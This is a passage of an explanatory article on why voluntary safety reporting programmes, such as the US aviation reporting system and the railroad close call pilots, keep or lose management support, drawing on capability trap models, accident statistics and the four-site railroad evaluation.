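# How safety reporting programmes keep or lose management support after early gains

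## What safety reporting programmes are and what they need from management

In a voluntary safety reporting programme, workers choose to report errors, hazards and close calls, usually in return for confidentiality and some protection from discipline. A close call, or near miss, is an event or condition that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a train that runs too fast past a track gang and hits nobody. Airlines, railways, chemical plants, nuclear operators and hospitals run such programmes. Some programmes show results within a year or two and then lose the time, money or protection that managers gave them at the start. This happens partly because managers have to supply so much before a report changes anything.

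The case for collecting reports of near misses rests on the claim that they share causes with accidents. Gnoni and Saleh (2017), in *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*, treat an accident as the end of a sequence of events, and a near miss as nearly the same sequence with a few ingredients absent. If so, an organisation can learn about its next accident from less harmful events. But often only one person knows about a near miss, and that person may have broken a rule in the course of it.

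A reporting programme is one part of a safety management system, which is an organisation's formal procedures for finding hazards, judging risks, acting on them and checking the result. The system also draws on inspections, accident investigations and data recorders, but a reporting programme adds the hazards that only the people doing the work can see. Gnoni and Saleh found no established standard for near-miss systems, though the frameworks they reviewed follow much the same steps. Someone reports the event, someone sorts the urgent reports from the rest, analysts look for causes, managers take corrective action (a change to equipment, rules, training or procedures), and someone checks whether it worked. A basic reporting programme covers only the first step. Fuller ones also cover the analysis, but the decision, the money and the change itself have to come from the rest of the safety management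 system, so a company can collect excellent reports without becoming any safer.

### The exchange of information for protection

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began work in the United States on 15 April 1976, shows how a reporting programme can protect the people who report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, wanted pilots and controllers to describe their own mistakes, but its power to punish them for those mistakes gave them a reason not to. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, the FAA therefore turned to NASA, the space agency, a research organisation without regulatory or enforcement authority. NASA became the third party, an outside body that receives reports and removes names before the regulator, or in other programmes the employer, sees them.

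The FAA gives reporters limited immunity from enforcement action if they file within 10 days of the incident. It also may not ask NASA who filed a report, and NASA may not tell it. Secrecy protects a pilot whose mistake nobody else noticed, while immunity helps if the mistake comes to light some other way. AOPA, the US pilots' association, describes a "significant bureaucratic battle" before the programme got immunity strong enough to persuade people to report. It also credits the founding legislation with building trust by naming NASA as the recipient of reports, presumably because looser wording would have let somebody choose a less trusted body later.

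The FAA pays for the collection and analysis of reports, and NASA contributes in kind (FAA, *NASA Reporting*). The FAA therefore funds a growing collection of admitted errors while promising not to seek the identities of the people who reported them. NASA had counted more than 1.3 million reports by May 2017 (NASA, 2017).

NASA's analysts mostly share what they learn with the aviation community at large, through alerts, a newsletter and a public database. An individual airline doesn't have to convene a team or spend money to keep the system going, but the railroad version requires far more from the employer.

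### One report, from the cab to the bulletin

In 2007 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US railroad regulator, began a trial of the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which grew to two freight and two passenger railroads. Its designers kept the third party and the protection from discipline, but they sent the reports, without names, back to the railroad they came from. *Developing an Effective Corrective Action Process* (Multer, Ranney and colleagues, 2013) explains that insiders know how the work is really done, that workers and managers see more of an event when they analyse it together, and that a railroad is more likely to act when it has found a cause for itself. This made the system depend on the railroad's own managers at nearly every step. Trials of the design continue, and the FRA's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026)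 covers a pilot at a Class I railroad, the category for the largest US carriers.

Speed restrictions show how reporting programmes depend on management. Train crews carry bulletins that list temporary speed limits, for instance where gangs are repairing track. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Sample C3RS Corrective Actions from Different Carrier Peer Review Teams (PRTs)* notes that some railroads added new restrictions in the order they came in, so the list did not match the order of locations along the line. The problem was worse at one pilot site, where crews at times had to read the paperwork from right to left and from bottom to top, according to *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019). Three of the four pilot sites eventually reformatted their bulletins. Confidentiality prevents an outsider from following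 one real report from start to finish, but the steps are on record.

An engineer who mistakenly drives through a restricted section at normal speed can avoid punishment by staying silent if nobody saw. According to Trains' *Confidential Close Call reporting basics*, an engineer at New Jersey Transit whose error was discovered used to face a mandatory suspension of up to 30 days, and for certain violations federal rules take away an engineer's certificate. So management must first offer discipline protection, a promise not to punish employees for errors they report, within stated limits. The railroad, the unions and the FRA include this promise in a programme agreement, a signed document that sets the programme's rules and end date. The FRA also grants a waiver so that the railroad can lawfully leave the error unpunished. It took two years just to negotiate the model text for the agreement.

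The employee sends her report to a third party, which was the Bureau of Transportation Statistics for the first three sites and is now NASA. An analyst there may interview her to fill gaps, then combines her account with any others of the same event, removes details that could identify her and sends the result to the railroad. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) pays for this work. Management must show restraint, so a manager who reads that somebody was speeding must not try to find the driver.

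The report then goes to the peer review team, a group of union representatives, managers and an FRA inspector that analyses reports and proposes corrective actions. The members trace the causes back step by step, asking why the train was too fast, then why the crew missed the restriction. A single report of this kind can look like carelessness, but several from different crews suggest a problem with the paperwork.

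From this point on, the railroad's costs rise. The teams had between 12 and 24 members, and Multer and colleagues point out that the railroad paid these workers and managers for their hours of analysis and also paid others to cover their normal jobs. Management's budget therefore determined how often a team could meet. The teams also needed more expertise, because their members knew train operations well but knew much less about maintenance or how to cost a proposal. Ranney and colleagues found that one site's team produced more robust analyses and corrective actions after it gained a problem-solving expert.

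A peer review team can only recommend changes. A friendly local manager can sometimes make a change at once, but larger changes go to a support team of middle and senior managers. The bulletin needed that level of authority because the new layout at Site 1 (the evaluators disguised the railroads' names) required editing corporate software. Site 1 also agreed to merge slow zones within ten miles of each other so that crews would not keep braking and accelerating. Senior managers had to step in because the merger needed the cooperation of the track maintenance department, which answered to a different chain of command. Interviewees said this change was difficult to sustain.

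The new form at Site 1 reads left to right and top to bottom. Site 2 put the daily restrictions on one page and fitted a clip in the cab to keep the page in view. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Risk Mitigation Success Stories* (2024) still lists streamlined daily bulletins among its examples, and that change also followed several reports of confusion.

A busy railroad can easily skip the two remaining jobs. The first is to tell crews that the form changed because of their reports. Workers told the evaluators that without such feedback they could not be sure their reporting mattered. The second is to find out whether speeding fell, which nobody knows in the case of the bulletins. Excess speed was the most common category of analysed case across the four sites, but Ranney and colleagues had no reliable measure of speeding and could not say whether the corrective actions worked.

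### What managers say and what they provide

Management commitment means what managers give a programme: money, staff time, authority to make changes, protection for reporters and their own attention. Their stated opinions are weak evidence of it, because a manager can believe that the company takes safety seriously and still cut the hours of the people who read the reports. When Ranney and colleagues surveyed safety culture at the pilot sites, they left managers out of the final analysis because too few answered the last round, and those who answered the first had given ratings so high that there was little room for improvement.

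When managers promise support but do not provide it, it is often because nobody has taken on the necessary work, rather than because of bad faith. Multer and colleagues found that when peer review teams recommended a deeper investigation, managers might ask the team to carry it out, even though it lacked the skills, resources or authority to do so. Responsibility for the business case for each proposal was also unclear. Support teams wanted to know how frequent and serious a problem was before they spent money on it, but the peer review teams did not know how to work that out. The programme's rules did not assign the task, so each group could blame the other.

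Each part of commitment leaves traces that an outsider can check without asking for anybody's opinion.

| What managers give | Signs that they are giving it | Signs that it is draining away |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | The review team meets on schedule, and the employer pays for members' hours and for their stand-ins | Meetings lapse; members analyse reports on top of a full job |
| Money and expertise | Repairs have a budget; the team has an analyst who can cost a proposal | Approved changes wait for funds; the team has to find its own data |
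| Authority | Named managers accept or refuse each proposal and give reasons | Posters and reminders get through, while changes to software or company rules stall |
| Discipline protection | The agreement and any waiver are in force; managers settle disputed cases in ways that keep workers reporting | A reporter loses pay over a reported event; an agreement expires with no successor |
| Attention | Senior managers follow the results, tell workers what changed and groom replacements for departing supporters | No one can say which corrective actions are finished |

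Several of these signs come from the pilots. At one site a worker lost six months of work after managers disciplined him for an offence related to his report. At every site, managers who had championed the programme were promoted, retired or changed jobs, and their successors frequently lacked the same interest. Management attention probably goes first, since it can lapse without a formal decision. Records were poor even where a programme was working. All four sites recorded corrective actions in several places, often without noting who was responsible or whether the work was complete, so the last row of the table is hard for outsiders to assess and, it seems, for the sites themselves.

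### Early gains and the trouble with counting reports

Early gains are the improvements that appear in a programme's first one to three years. Some of these gains are new information. At three of the pilot sites, 56 percent of the reports concerned events the railroad would not otherwise have known about. Railroads also made quick fixes, such as painting hard-to-see switches, hanging reminder tags on throttle handles and moving a dumpster so that refuse lorries no longer stood on the track. Discipline hearings may become less common, and sometimes accidents do too, as derailments did at three of the four sites.

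Many of these repairs cost little. Multer and colleagues found that the teams tended to recommend local fixes and address symptoms, and seldom dealt with causes in other departments. If that pattern is general, a programme can look like a success before anyone has asked management for something expensive. The harder requests come later, when a railroad may already be tempted to take back staff time. Taking it back is the start of what modellers call a capability trap, in which time taken from improvement raises output at first and then lowers it.

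The number of reports is usually the first visible gain, but it is a poor guide to what has changed. Reports to the aviation system rose from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, but flying is unlikely to have become ten times as dangerous. NASA's *C3RS Inside The Rail* (2019) lists 311 reports to the railroad programme in February of that year, 353 in March and 386 in April. That rise could reflect more hazards, more trust, a recruitment drive or more workers entitled to report.

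Dividing by the number of eligible workers rules out that last possibility. Ranney and colleagues did this for the pilot sites and looked for events that might explain the changes.

| Site | Monthly reports per 100 eligible workers, early | Later | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.87 | Another large safety programme started |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Staff changed at the third party |
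| 3 | 0.57 | 0.80 | Workers needed time to learn about the programme and trust it |
| 4 | 3.10 | No significant change | None needed |

The explanations are guesses that fit the timing. None of them concerns how dangerous the railroad was, and reporting rates do not reflect how well the programme worked. Site 1 had the largest fall in derailments of the four sites, although its reporting rate dropped by more than a third. Workers at Site 4 reported far more often than anyone else, but it was the worst-run pilot and showed no significant gain in safety. The count alone does not show whether reports fell because hazards have gone, because workers are tired of writing reports that nobody answers, or because they are afraid of punishment. Workers also tend to report what earns protection and what their training emphasised, so the most reported type of hazard may not be the largest. Ranney and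 colleagues came to value detail over volume, because a team can find causes in a few full accounts but not in many thin ones.

Site 2 shows how the ambiguity can hurt a programme that is working. A run-through switch is one that a train has forced its way through while the switch was set for another track, and the damage can derail a later train. Crews there used to try to repair these switches themselves, often badly, to avoid discipline. Once they had protection, they called a supervisor, and qualified staff made the repair. Recorded run-through switches rose, but derailments caused by them fell during the periods when crews were reporting. Some people took the higher count to mean that things were getting worse, and thought less of the programme.

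## Models of why support falls after early results

At Site 2, some people thought less of a working programme because they misread a count. Models of organisations offer a more general explanation, in which capable managers take time and money away from something useful because they have learned from experience that they can. Researchers developed most of these models to explain why quality and maintenance programmes fade in factories and refineries. Like those programmes, a safety reporting programme takes hours from people who could be running trains or making products, and its benefits come later and are hard to see.

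### The capability trap

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) start from the premise that a process's output depends on the hours people work and on the process's capability, meaning how much usable output each hour yields. A manager who misses a target and cannot hire people or buy equipment can either press staff to work more hours or give them time to raise capability by maintaining machines, training, and tracing the causes of defects.

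An extra hour of production work adds only that hour's output. An hour spent looking for the cause of a defect produces no immediate output and may not find the cause, but if it succeeds, it raises the yield of every later hour. Capability also decays as machines wear, procedures go out of date and experienced people leave, so keeping it steady takes continuous work.

Organisations fall into the trap gradually. Output falls short of the target, managers press for more work, and people give up their breaks and evenings. When they have no more free time to give up, they cut the time they spend on improvement. They skip a team meeting, put off a machine's scheduled maintenance or leave a design undocumented. Output rises at once because those hours go to production and capability has not yet fallen. Months later, capability has fallen and output drops below the target again. Managers then press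 harder on people who have less improvement time left to cut.

The same loop can also run upward, because a plant that raises its capability meets its targets more easily and can spare more time for improvement. In most of the organisations that Repenning and Sterman studied, though, the loop ran downward. Even where a programme had produced early results, many managers soon responded to cost and schedule pressures by cutting staff or raising targets, which used up the time the programme had freed.

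A hypothetical example shows how long the damage can stay hidden. Suppose workshop staff spend 20 percent of their working time on improvement, just enough to hold capability at 1, so monthly output is 0.80. Without this work, capability decays by 2 percent a month. If the manager cuts improvement time to nothing, output jumps to 1.00, and after t months it is 0.98^t.

| Months since the cut | Monthly output | Total output since the cut | Total without the cut | Difference |
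|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 5.7 | 4.8 | +0.9 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 10.8 | 9.6 | +1.2 |
| 18 | 0.70 | 15.2 | 14.4 | +0.8 |
| 24 | 0.62 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| 36 | 0.48 | 25.8 | 28.8 | −3.0 |

Monthly output falls below its old level of 0.80 after about 11 months, but for about 24 months total output remains higher than it would have been without the cut. The lead is greatest at around 12 months, so a manager whose company judges results once a year would go into the first review when the cut looks best.

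If the manager restores the 20 percent after a year, output drops at once from 0.78 to 0.63 and stays there, because 20 percent only holds capability steady. Recovery would take more improvement time than the workshop gave up. Repenning and Sterman call this pattern "worse-before-better". A manager who has just seen the opposite for most of a year has little reason to expect it.

The result depends heavily on the rate of decay. At 5 percent a month, output would fall below its old level after about four months, soon enough for an attentive manager to connect the fall with the cut. At half a percent a month, this would take nearly four years, and the workshop may have a different manager by then.

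### How experience teaches managers to cut

Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, give another reason why the first cuts look harmless. They distinguish defects from the underlying problems that produce them, and treat those problems as a stock that grows when new problems arise and shrinks when people correct them. Suppose a railroad's review team gets ten hazards fixed each month while six new ones appear. If managers cut the team's hours so that it fixes seven, the number of hazards still falls, only more slowly, and managers reasonably conclude that the team had hours to spare. After another cut the team fixes five and the number of hazards begins to rise, but there is no visible sign of the change, and the new hazards may take years to hurt anyone.

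I find nothing mysterious in managers who behave this way, given what they can see.

Defective goods are visible on the factory floor and have a value in the accounts, while their cause lies in a machine setting or in how two departments work together. The output of an extra shift is also more predictable than the result of an experiment, which may yield nothing. One executive in the study imagined a general manager telling the company's president that they had missed their profit target by spending the money on a design process that would not be fully in use for five years.

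When output falls, managers have to decide whether the process or the people are at fault. The "fundamental attribution error" is the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their situation. Repenning and Sterman argue that managers are especially prone to it, because the worker is standing next to the defect, while the maintenance was neglected months earlier.

In their example of how the error confirms itself, output falls short by six hours of productive work per person per week. Managers suspect slacking and apply pressure. Workers find two hours by cutting breaks and idle time, and quietly take the other four from training and improvement. Managers see output rise by six hours' worth and conclude that each worker had six hours of slack, when the true figure was two. When capability later falls, managers remember that pressure worked.

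Workers help to prolong the mistake by hiding what they have given up. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped that somebody else's problem would come to light first. This would badly damage a reporting programme, which needs people to admit problems early. A manager who believes that workers are careless may also think that protecting reporters from discipline shields the guilty.

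### What the model rests on

The model is based on a study of a large US carmaker's division that designed and made electronic components. The researchers held 64 formal interviews with 56 people, from the executive in charge to machine operators, about two completed initiatives. One cut the average time to make a product from about 15 days to less than one between 1988 and 1995, and freed so much floor space that the division no longer needed two of its five planned new plants. The other was meant to speed up product development, but none of the engineers interviewed believed it had materially changed their work.

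The development initiative failed even though it had more support than the manufacturing initiative, which the same executive led. According to The Systems Thinker's *Superstitious Learning*, the manufacturing initiative had almost no budget and a staff of four, while the development initiative had top management's backing and ample resources for training. Repenning and Sterman attribute the different outcomes to delay. Making a product never took more than a month, so the executive had to stay committed for only a few months before results appeared, and little else changed in the meantime. Development projects took more than three years, during which the company's technology, staff and structure all changed.

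They therefore expect the trap to be most common where the benefits of improvement arrive late, where much else changes in the meantime, and where people and machines are already fully occupied. Reporting programmes look vulnerable in all these ways. Their main benefit is accidents that do not happen, and the people on their review teams have other jobs. Quick repairs are an exception, and may sustain a programme through its first year or two.

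This is limited evidence for a general theory. Repenning and Sterman acknowledge that they studied one organisation and relied on people's memories, though they checked those memories against company records where they could. They chose two initiatives, neither of them about accidents, because one was a dramatic success and the other a failure. They worked out their explanation afterwards, so the contrast between the two cannot test it.

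Their 2001 article includes two cases from chemical plants and refineries that are closer to the subject of safety. By 1991 the chemical company DuPont was spending 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance, per dollar of plant value, than the industry's leaders, yet its equipment was available 10 to 15 percent less of the time. A team traced this to years of cost cutting. Mechanics who spent their days on breakdowns had no time to prevent the next ones. The team turned its model into a game in which players ran a plant and went through the whole cycle in a few hours. At plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent, while at 23 comparable plants that had not, costs rose by 7 percent. Better-run plants may have been quicker to adopt the programme, so it may not explain the whole difference.

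DuPont is also the clearest case of early gains weakening support. A team member predicted that once the problems decreased, "people will be taken away from the effort" and the problems would return. Company-wide cost cutting then took staff away and limited the programme's growth, but Repenning and Sterman do not report whether the breakdowns returned.

At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, which began using the same game in 1994, maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months. Managers had seen this pattern in the game and carried on. Safety incidents and lost hours later fell to a quarter of their earlier level. BP's head office nevertheless decided, for other reasons, to sell the refinery. It announced the decision in January 1996 and, after finding no satisfactory buyer, said it would close the site. The improvements helped to attract a buyer in 1998.

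### Why accident counts mislead

A factory in the capability trap gets a late warning when its output falls. Serious accidents are a much poorer signal because they are rare, and chance changes the yearly count a good deal even when the underlying danger stays the same. The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which applies when events occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the average is m a year, the probability of exactly k events in a year is e^(−m) × m^k / k!.

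Suppose a programme cuts a company's expected accidents from 10 a year to 7, which would be an excellent result. The company would still have about a 17 percent chance of 10 or more accidents in any one year, and over five years the chance of at least one such year is about 60 percent. In that year the programme would seem to have achieved nothing.

Suppose that managers cancel the programme and the expected number of accidents rises only to 8, because some of the repairs last. There will be 7 or fewer accidents the next year about 45 percent of the time. If the managers cancelled straight after an unlucky year of 10 or more, they will see accidents fall about 72 percent of the time, even though their decision made the workplace more dangerous.

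Waiting for more data is slow. The company would need about 60 years at an average of 7 accidents a year, and another 60 at 8, for the expected difference between the two periods to reach twice its standard deviation. Even the original improvement from 10 to 7 would need nearly 8 years on each side. A company ten times the size, with ten times the accidents, would need a tenth of the time. Close calls are more numerous than accidents, but their count depends on how willing people are to report them.

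Another problem arises when a programme begins after a bad year, as many presumably do. Suppose the company's true average stays at 10 accidents a year and it starts a programme only after a year with 14 or more. Such years average about 15.4 accidents, and the years that follow them average 10, so a programme with no effect would appear to cut accidents by about a third. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A more ordinary result tends to follow an extreme one, because the extreme one was partly luck.

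Regression to the mean exaggerates a new programme's early effect and then makes the programme look as if it has stalled. If the programme lowers the average to 7 accidents, the first year's fall from about 15 will make it look as if the programme cut accidents by more than half. Later years cannot show another fall of that size. Managers who took the first fall as the normal rate of progress may decide that the programme has run out of things to fix, even though it is preventing as many accidents as before.

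### Drift without a decision

In the capability trap, somebody takes hours away from improvement, but *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how safety can wear away without anyone making a decision about safety. After decades of work on industrial risk, Rasmussen had come to doubt accounts of accidents that stopped at somebody's error.

Rasmussen pictured work as movement within a space that has limits on several sides. Past one limit the company fails financially, past another the workload becomes more than people will accept, and past a third the work is no longer safe. People constantly vary how they do a job to suit the day's conditions, and he compared these small variations to the random movement of molecules in a gas. But managers push for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move the work towards the safety limit.

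People often cannot tell how close that limit is, because hazardous systems have several layers of defence and breaching one usually has no visible effect. A crew that skips a check and arrives safely concludes that skipping it is safe, but that depends on what people in other departments have skipped. Rasmussen illustrated this with the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, where different people had made decisions about the vessel, cargo, passengers and timetable without seeing how those decisions combined.

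A safety campaign pushes the other way, but in Rasmussen's account it works only while the push continues. This is a serious difficulty for a reporting programme treated as a project with an end, because the pressures it opposes come from the ordinary running of the business and are still there after it succeeds. Rasmussen also did not think wider safety margins were a reliable answer, since people tend to adapt and use them up. He preferred to make the limits visible to the people working near them and to let those people practise dealing with them. Close call reports could help make the limits visible, because each one describes where somebody came near a limit.

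The psychologist James Reason described a conflict between production and protection. Both depend on the same managers and the same budget. Production yields figures every day, but protection succeeds when accidents do not happen, which makes its budget hard to justify.

Later simulations turn these ideas into equations. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift that Rasmussen described, which is some evidence that his account is consistent, though a model built from a theory cannot show that companies behave that way. Lyneis and Madnick (2009), in *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety*, describe the effect of quick fixes, such as enforcing existing rules more strictly after an incident. If incidents then fall, managers have less reason to ask why people broke the rules or whether the rules were any good. Lyneis and Madnick also argue that commitment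 to safety has to include time for safety tasks, since a manager who enforces a rule without allowing time to follow it adds to the pressure.

### What happens to lessons in quiet years

Cooke and Rohleder (2006), in *Learning from incidents*, simulated an organisation that uses small incidents to fight complacency and prevent disasters. Cooke, who had been a safety director at a chemical company, had already described a similar model in detail in *Learning from Incidents* (2003). He wanted to know how an organisation might avoid learning only from its disasters.

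His model centres on a stock of lessons, which grows through investigations and shrinks through forgetting. The more lessons an organisation retains, the more corrective action it takes and the less severe its incidents become. In one simulation, there are no incidents for the first 50 weeks. The lessons fade and the likely severity of the next incident rises, although the company looks safe on its record. From week 50 there is one incident a week, the stock of lessons recovers, and severity falls to a low level.

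Managers affect this cycle at several points. Their commitment determines how often the organisation applies what it has learned. It also influences workers' commitment, which determines how many incidents they report. The quality of investigations depends on the gap between actual losses and the losses managers consider acceptable. Cooke points out that losses must always stay somewhat above the acceptable level, or nothing would drive the system. In the model, managers' support for a programme depends on this gap, so the programme can never close it completely.

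His solution is to stop relying on losses to keep people interested. Expected loss is the expected number of incidents multiplied by their expected severity, so a company can have many incidents and lose very little if each one is minor. As performance improves, managers can lower the threshold for reporting until it includes events that caused no loss. People then keep learning while nobody is getting hurt. Of the arguments in these models, this one best supports close call reporting in particular.

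Reports are useful only if somebody has time to read them. Cooke warns that too many incidents can overwhelm the people who investigate them, yet his model places no limit on the resources for investigation, which managers tend to withdraw. He also chose his equations to produce the behaviour he expected. The model assumes that lessons fade in quiet periods, which is plausible, but it cannot show how fast they fade in a real company.

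### When cutting back is the right decision

Managers who reduce support may be right to do so. A new programme finds the easy repairs first, as the railroad teams did with their painted switches and reminder tags, and later repairs cost more for each accident they prevent. Repenning and Sterman themselves cite research by Arthur Schneiderman, who found that improvement has a half-life, the time a process takes to halve its defects. If the half-life is a year and a workplace starts with 100 hazards, the programme removes 50 in the first year, 25 in the second and 12 or 13 in the third. If its budget stays the same, the cost of removing a hazard doubles every year. Eventually the money would prevent more harm elsewhere.

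The workshop example excludes this possibility by assuming that capability needs the full 20 percent of working time. If 5 percent were enough, cutting from 20 to 5 would permanently raise output from 0.80 to 0.95, and the manager would deserve some credit. Even the complete cut makes sense for a workshop that will close within two years, if only output matters. Output is seldom all that matters in safety, because workers and passengers bear much of the harm from an accident. A cut can therefore benefit the company and still do more harm than good overall.

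Managers who believe that the easy repairs are finished may be wrong. Before the carmaker's manufacturing initiative, many of its managers thought they had got all they could out of their technology, but production time then fell by more than 90%. At Lima, a team stopped the refinery from burning off butane. The job took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year, and team members had known about the problem and the remedy for eight years. People who are too busy to look for cheap repairs will not find any, and their managers may take this as a sign that none exist. But both examples come from successful programmes, and a management journal would be unlikely to report on a plant that searched for cheap repairs and found none.

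The two accounts are partly compatible. Support probably should fall from its level at launch, since there is less to repair, but not below the level needed to deal with new hazards and resist the drift that Rasmussen described. The accounts differ on whether managers stop reducing support at that level. Accident counts can rarely settle this within a manager's career, but other observations could.

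| What to observe | If returns really have fallen | If managers are in a capability trap |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals still waiting at the time of the cut | Few, and expensive for the harm they would prevent | Many, including cheap ones that nobody has time to carry out |
| What prompted the cut | A review of what recent repairs had achieved | A missed target or a budget squeeze, whatever the repairs had achieved |
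| Hazards that independent inspectors find afterwards | Steady or still falling | Falling more slowly, then rising |
| Emergency repairs and overtime | No lasting change | A growing share of all maintenance work |
| Monitoring | Continues, with an agreed point at which support returns | Ends along with the rest of the programme |
| What happens if support returns | Staff find few cheap repairs | Costs rise at first, then staff find cheap repairs quickly |

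The inspectors need to be independent because a cut may also discourage reporting, which would reduce the number of known hazards under either account. The reason for the cut is weaker evidence than the state of the waiting proposals, because a budget squeeze can coincide with falling returns. The most convincing test would reduce support at randomly chosen depots and inspect all depots for several years. Without such a test, a company would need good records from before the cut showing what its review team had proposed, what each proposal would cost and which repairs were complete. The railroad pilots' records were too poor for this kind of analysis.

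## Long-term evaluations of a railroad reporting programme

The railroad pilots are the closest thing to a test of these models, because evaluators followed them long enough to see which survived. The FRA funded a study of the first four railroads in its close call programme, C3RS. Evaluators followed each railroad for five years and then checked which had stayed in the programme. Two had left, including the one with the largest fall in derailments.

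### Four railroads, five years each

In 2002 researchers at the FRA noticed that human-error accidents had barely declined in ten years. The agency's database recorded what had happened in each accident but not why. Workers often knew why, but had good reason to keep it to themselves. Railroads relied heavily on discipline, and under the Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908, an injured railroad worker can get compensation only by proving that the employer was negligent. The amount depends on each side's share of the blame, so each gains by blaming the other.

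Few railroads wanted to try a programme so foreign to the industry, and recruiting took from 2004 to 2010. Union Pacific began in February 2007 with its North Platte area in Nebraska. Canadian Pacific followed in April 2008 with its Chicago area, New Jersey Transit in October 2009 and Amtrak in February 2011. The recruiters failed to enlist three others. The FRA required each railroad to stay for five years because it expected a pilot to need that long to work properly. At the railroads' request, the evaluators did not reveal which railroad was Site 1, 2, 3 or 4.

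Ranney and colleagues wanted to know whether a railroad could run the programme as designed, whether it made the work safer, and whether it would continue after the pilot ended. They collected evidence at the beginning, middle and end of each pilot, and returned to three of the four sites a few years later.

On each visit, the evaluators asked for 10 to 15 interviews of about half an hour, mostly with people outside the peer review team, and asked to meet sceptics as well as supporters. But managers on the review teams generally chose the interviewees, sometimes from whoever was passing through, so sceptical workers were usually interviewed only if a manager picked them.

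The evaluators also surveyed workers, but the results deserve little weight. They collected 3,521 questionnaires at three sites, while Site 3 ran its own survey. Questions included whether supervisors treated workers fairly and whether the company put safety before production. By a rough estimate, the share of workers who answered rose from 17 to 36 percent at Site 1 and fell from 69 to 34 percent at Site 4. When different people answer, the average can change even if nobody's opinion does. The evaluators adjusted for length of service and place of work, which only partly corrects for this. They also credited all four sites with some improvement in safety culture, including Site 4, where interviewees did not believe the programme had improved safety.

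The accident records are firmer evidence. Each railroad supplied records from the pilot and from about three or four years before it. These included derailments that caused too little damage to require a report to the FRA, which in 2010 meant less than $9,200. Most derailments are minor and happen in yards, so including them gave the evaluators many more events to count.

Traffic at Site 1 varied widely, so the evaluators divided its derailments by the number of cars moved. At Site 2 they allowed for snowfall, because heavy snow can cause derailments and several unusually snowy winters coincided with the programme. Figures from places without the programme were available only for Sites 1 and 4, so a decline at Sites 2 or 3 might reflect other changes on the railroad at the time.

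The evaluators could divide the "before" and "after" periods at the start of the programme, at the first corrective actions, or at a date when interviewees said they had noticed an improvement. In interim results for one disguised site, the Federal Railroad Administration (2015) used the first corrective action. The "before" period ran from three and a half years before the programme started until that action, and the "after" period covered the next four and three-quarter years. This choice is sensible because a report prevents nothing until somebody acts on it. Dates that interviewees suggest are more troubling because people tend to notice an improvement when accidents happen to be few. A comparison divided at such a date will tend to find a fall in accidents whether or not the programme caused one.

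The evaluators were also not fully independent of the programme. The Volpe Center, a research centre in the US Department of Transportation, supplied separate teams to set up the pilots and to evaluate them. The FRA paid for all the work and later used the good results to justify the programme's funding to Congress. An outside statistician checked the accident analysis from 2012 onwards, and the railroads commented on drafts. Nobody involved had much to gain from bad news, so the frank account of what went wrong at Site 4 is probably more reliable than the praise for the other sites.

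### Results at the four sites

The evaluators compared how well the sites ran their programmes by rating eight broad factors, such as the FRA's support, the railroad's contribution and the handling of disputes. The third column shows how many of the eight factors they rated good or very good on average.

| Site | Reports per 100 eligible workers a month | Factors rated good or better | Derailments | Fate |
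|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37, later 0.87 | 5 | Human-error derailments down 41 percent | Left |
| 2 | 0.75, later 0.45 | 6 | Down 30 percent in periods of high use | Stayed |
| 3 | 0.57, later 0.80 | 7 | Down about 20 percent, not statistically significant | Stayed |
| 4 | 3.10 throughout | 2 | No improvement | Left |

The evaluators judged the fall at Site 1 too large to be due to chance. But the other large safety programme that the site started less than two years into the pilot may have caused part of it.

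At Site 2 the 30 percent figure applies only to periods when the programme was in heavy use. Injuries among the staff it covered fell by 18 percent in the same periods. An effect that rises and falls with use of the programme is more convincing than a single fall, because a general trend towards safer railroads would not stop whenever reporting slackened. However, other things also affected how much the programme was used. For example, the review team was less active for a time after many of its members changed, and whatever disrupted the team may also have disrupted other safety work.

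Site 3's fall could easily be chance. Ranney and colleagues nevertheless gave the site their higher rating for impact, because a fall of that size would matter in practice. Such a fall is also hard to detect. Over two periods of equal length, a 20 percent fall reaches twice its standard deviation only if the first period has about 180 derailments, compared with about 38 for a 41 percent fall.

Across Sites 1, 2 and 3, the ratings for how well the programme was run rise from five to seven, while the reduction in derailments shrinks from 41 to 20 percent. Site 4 was so much worse than the rest that how well a programme is run probably does matter, but these measurements are too rough to distinguish a good programme from a fairly good one.

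### Why Site 1 left after its derailments fell

Site 1's managers planned to continue when the pilot ended, but the FRA then changed how reports were handled. A 2002 law on statistical confidentiality had protected the data held by the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, the first third party to handle the reports, so the Bureau could keep the originals and leave some location details in what it passed on. As a precaution, the Bureau loaded each month's new reports onto a secure laptop and posted it to the review team, which later posted it back for the next batch.

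The FRA decided to move every site to NASA. NASA had concluded that the same law did not suit voluntary reports and would restrict the sharing of safety information. NASA protects reporters by removing identifying details case by case and destroying the original reports.

Sharing reports among railroads was a large part of the programme's purpose for the FRA. The agency wanted a national database, with the names of people and railroads removed, so that a danger on one railroad could lead to a warning for all of them. It also wanted railroads to contribute to it in return for their waivers from the discipline rules.

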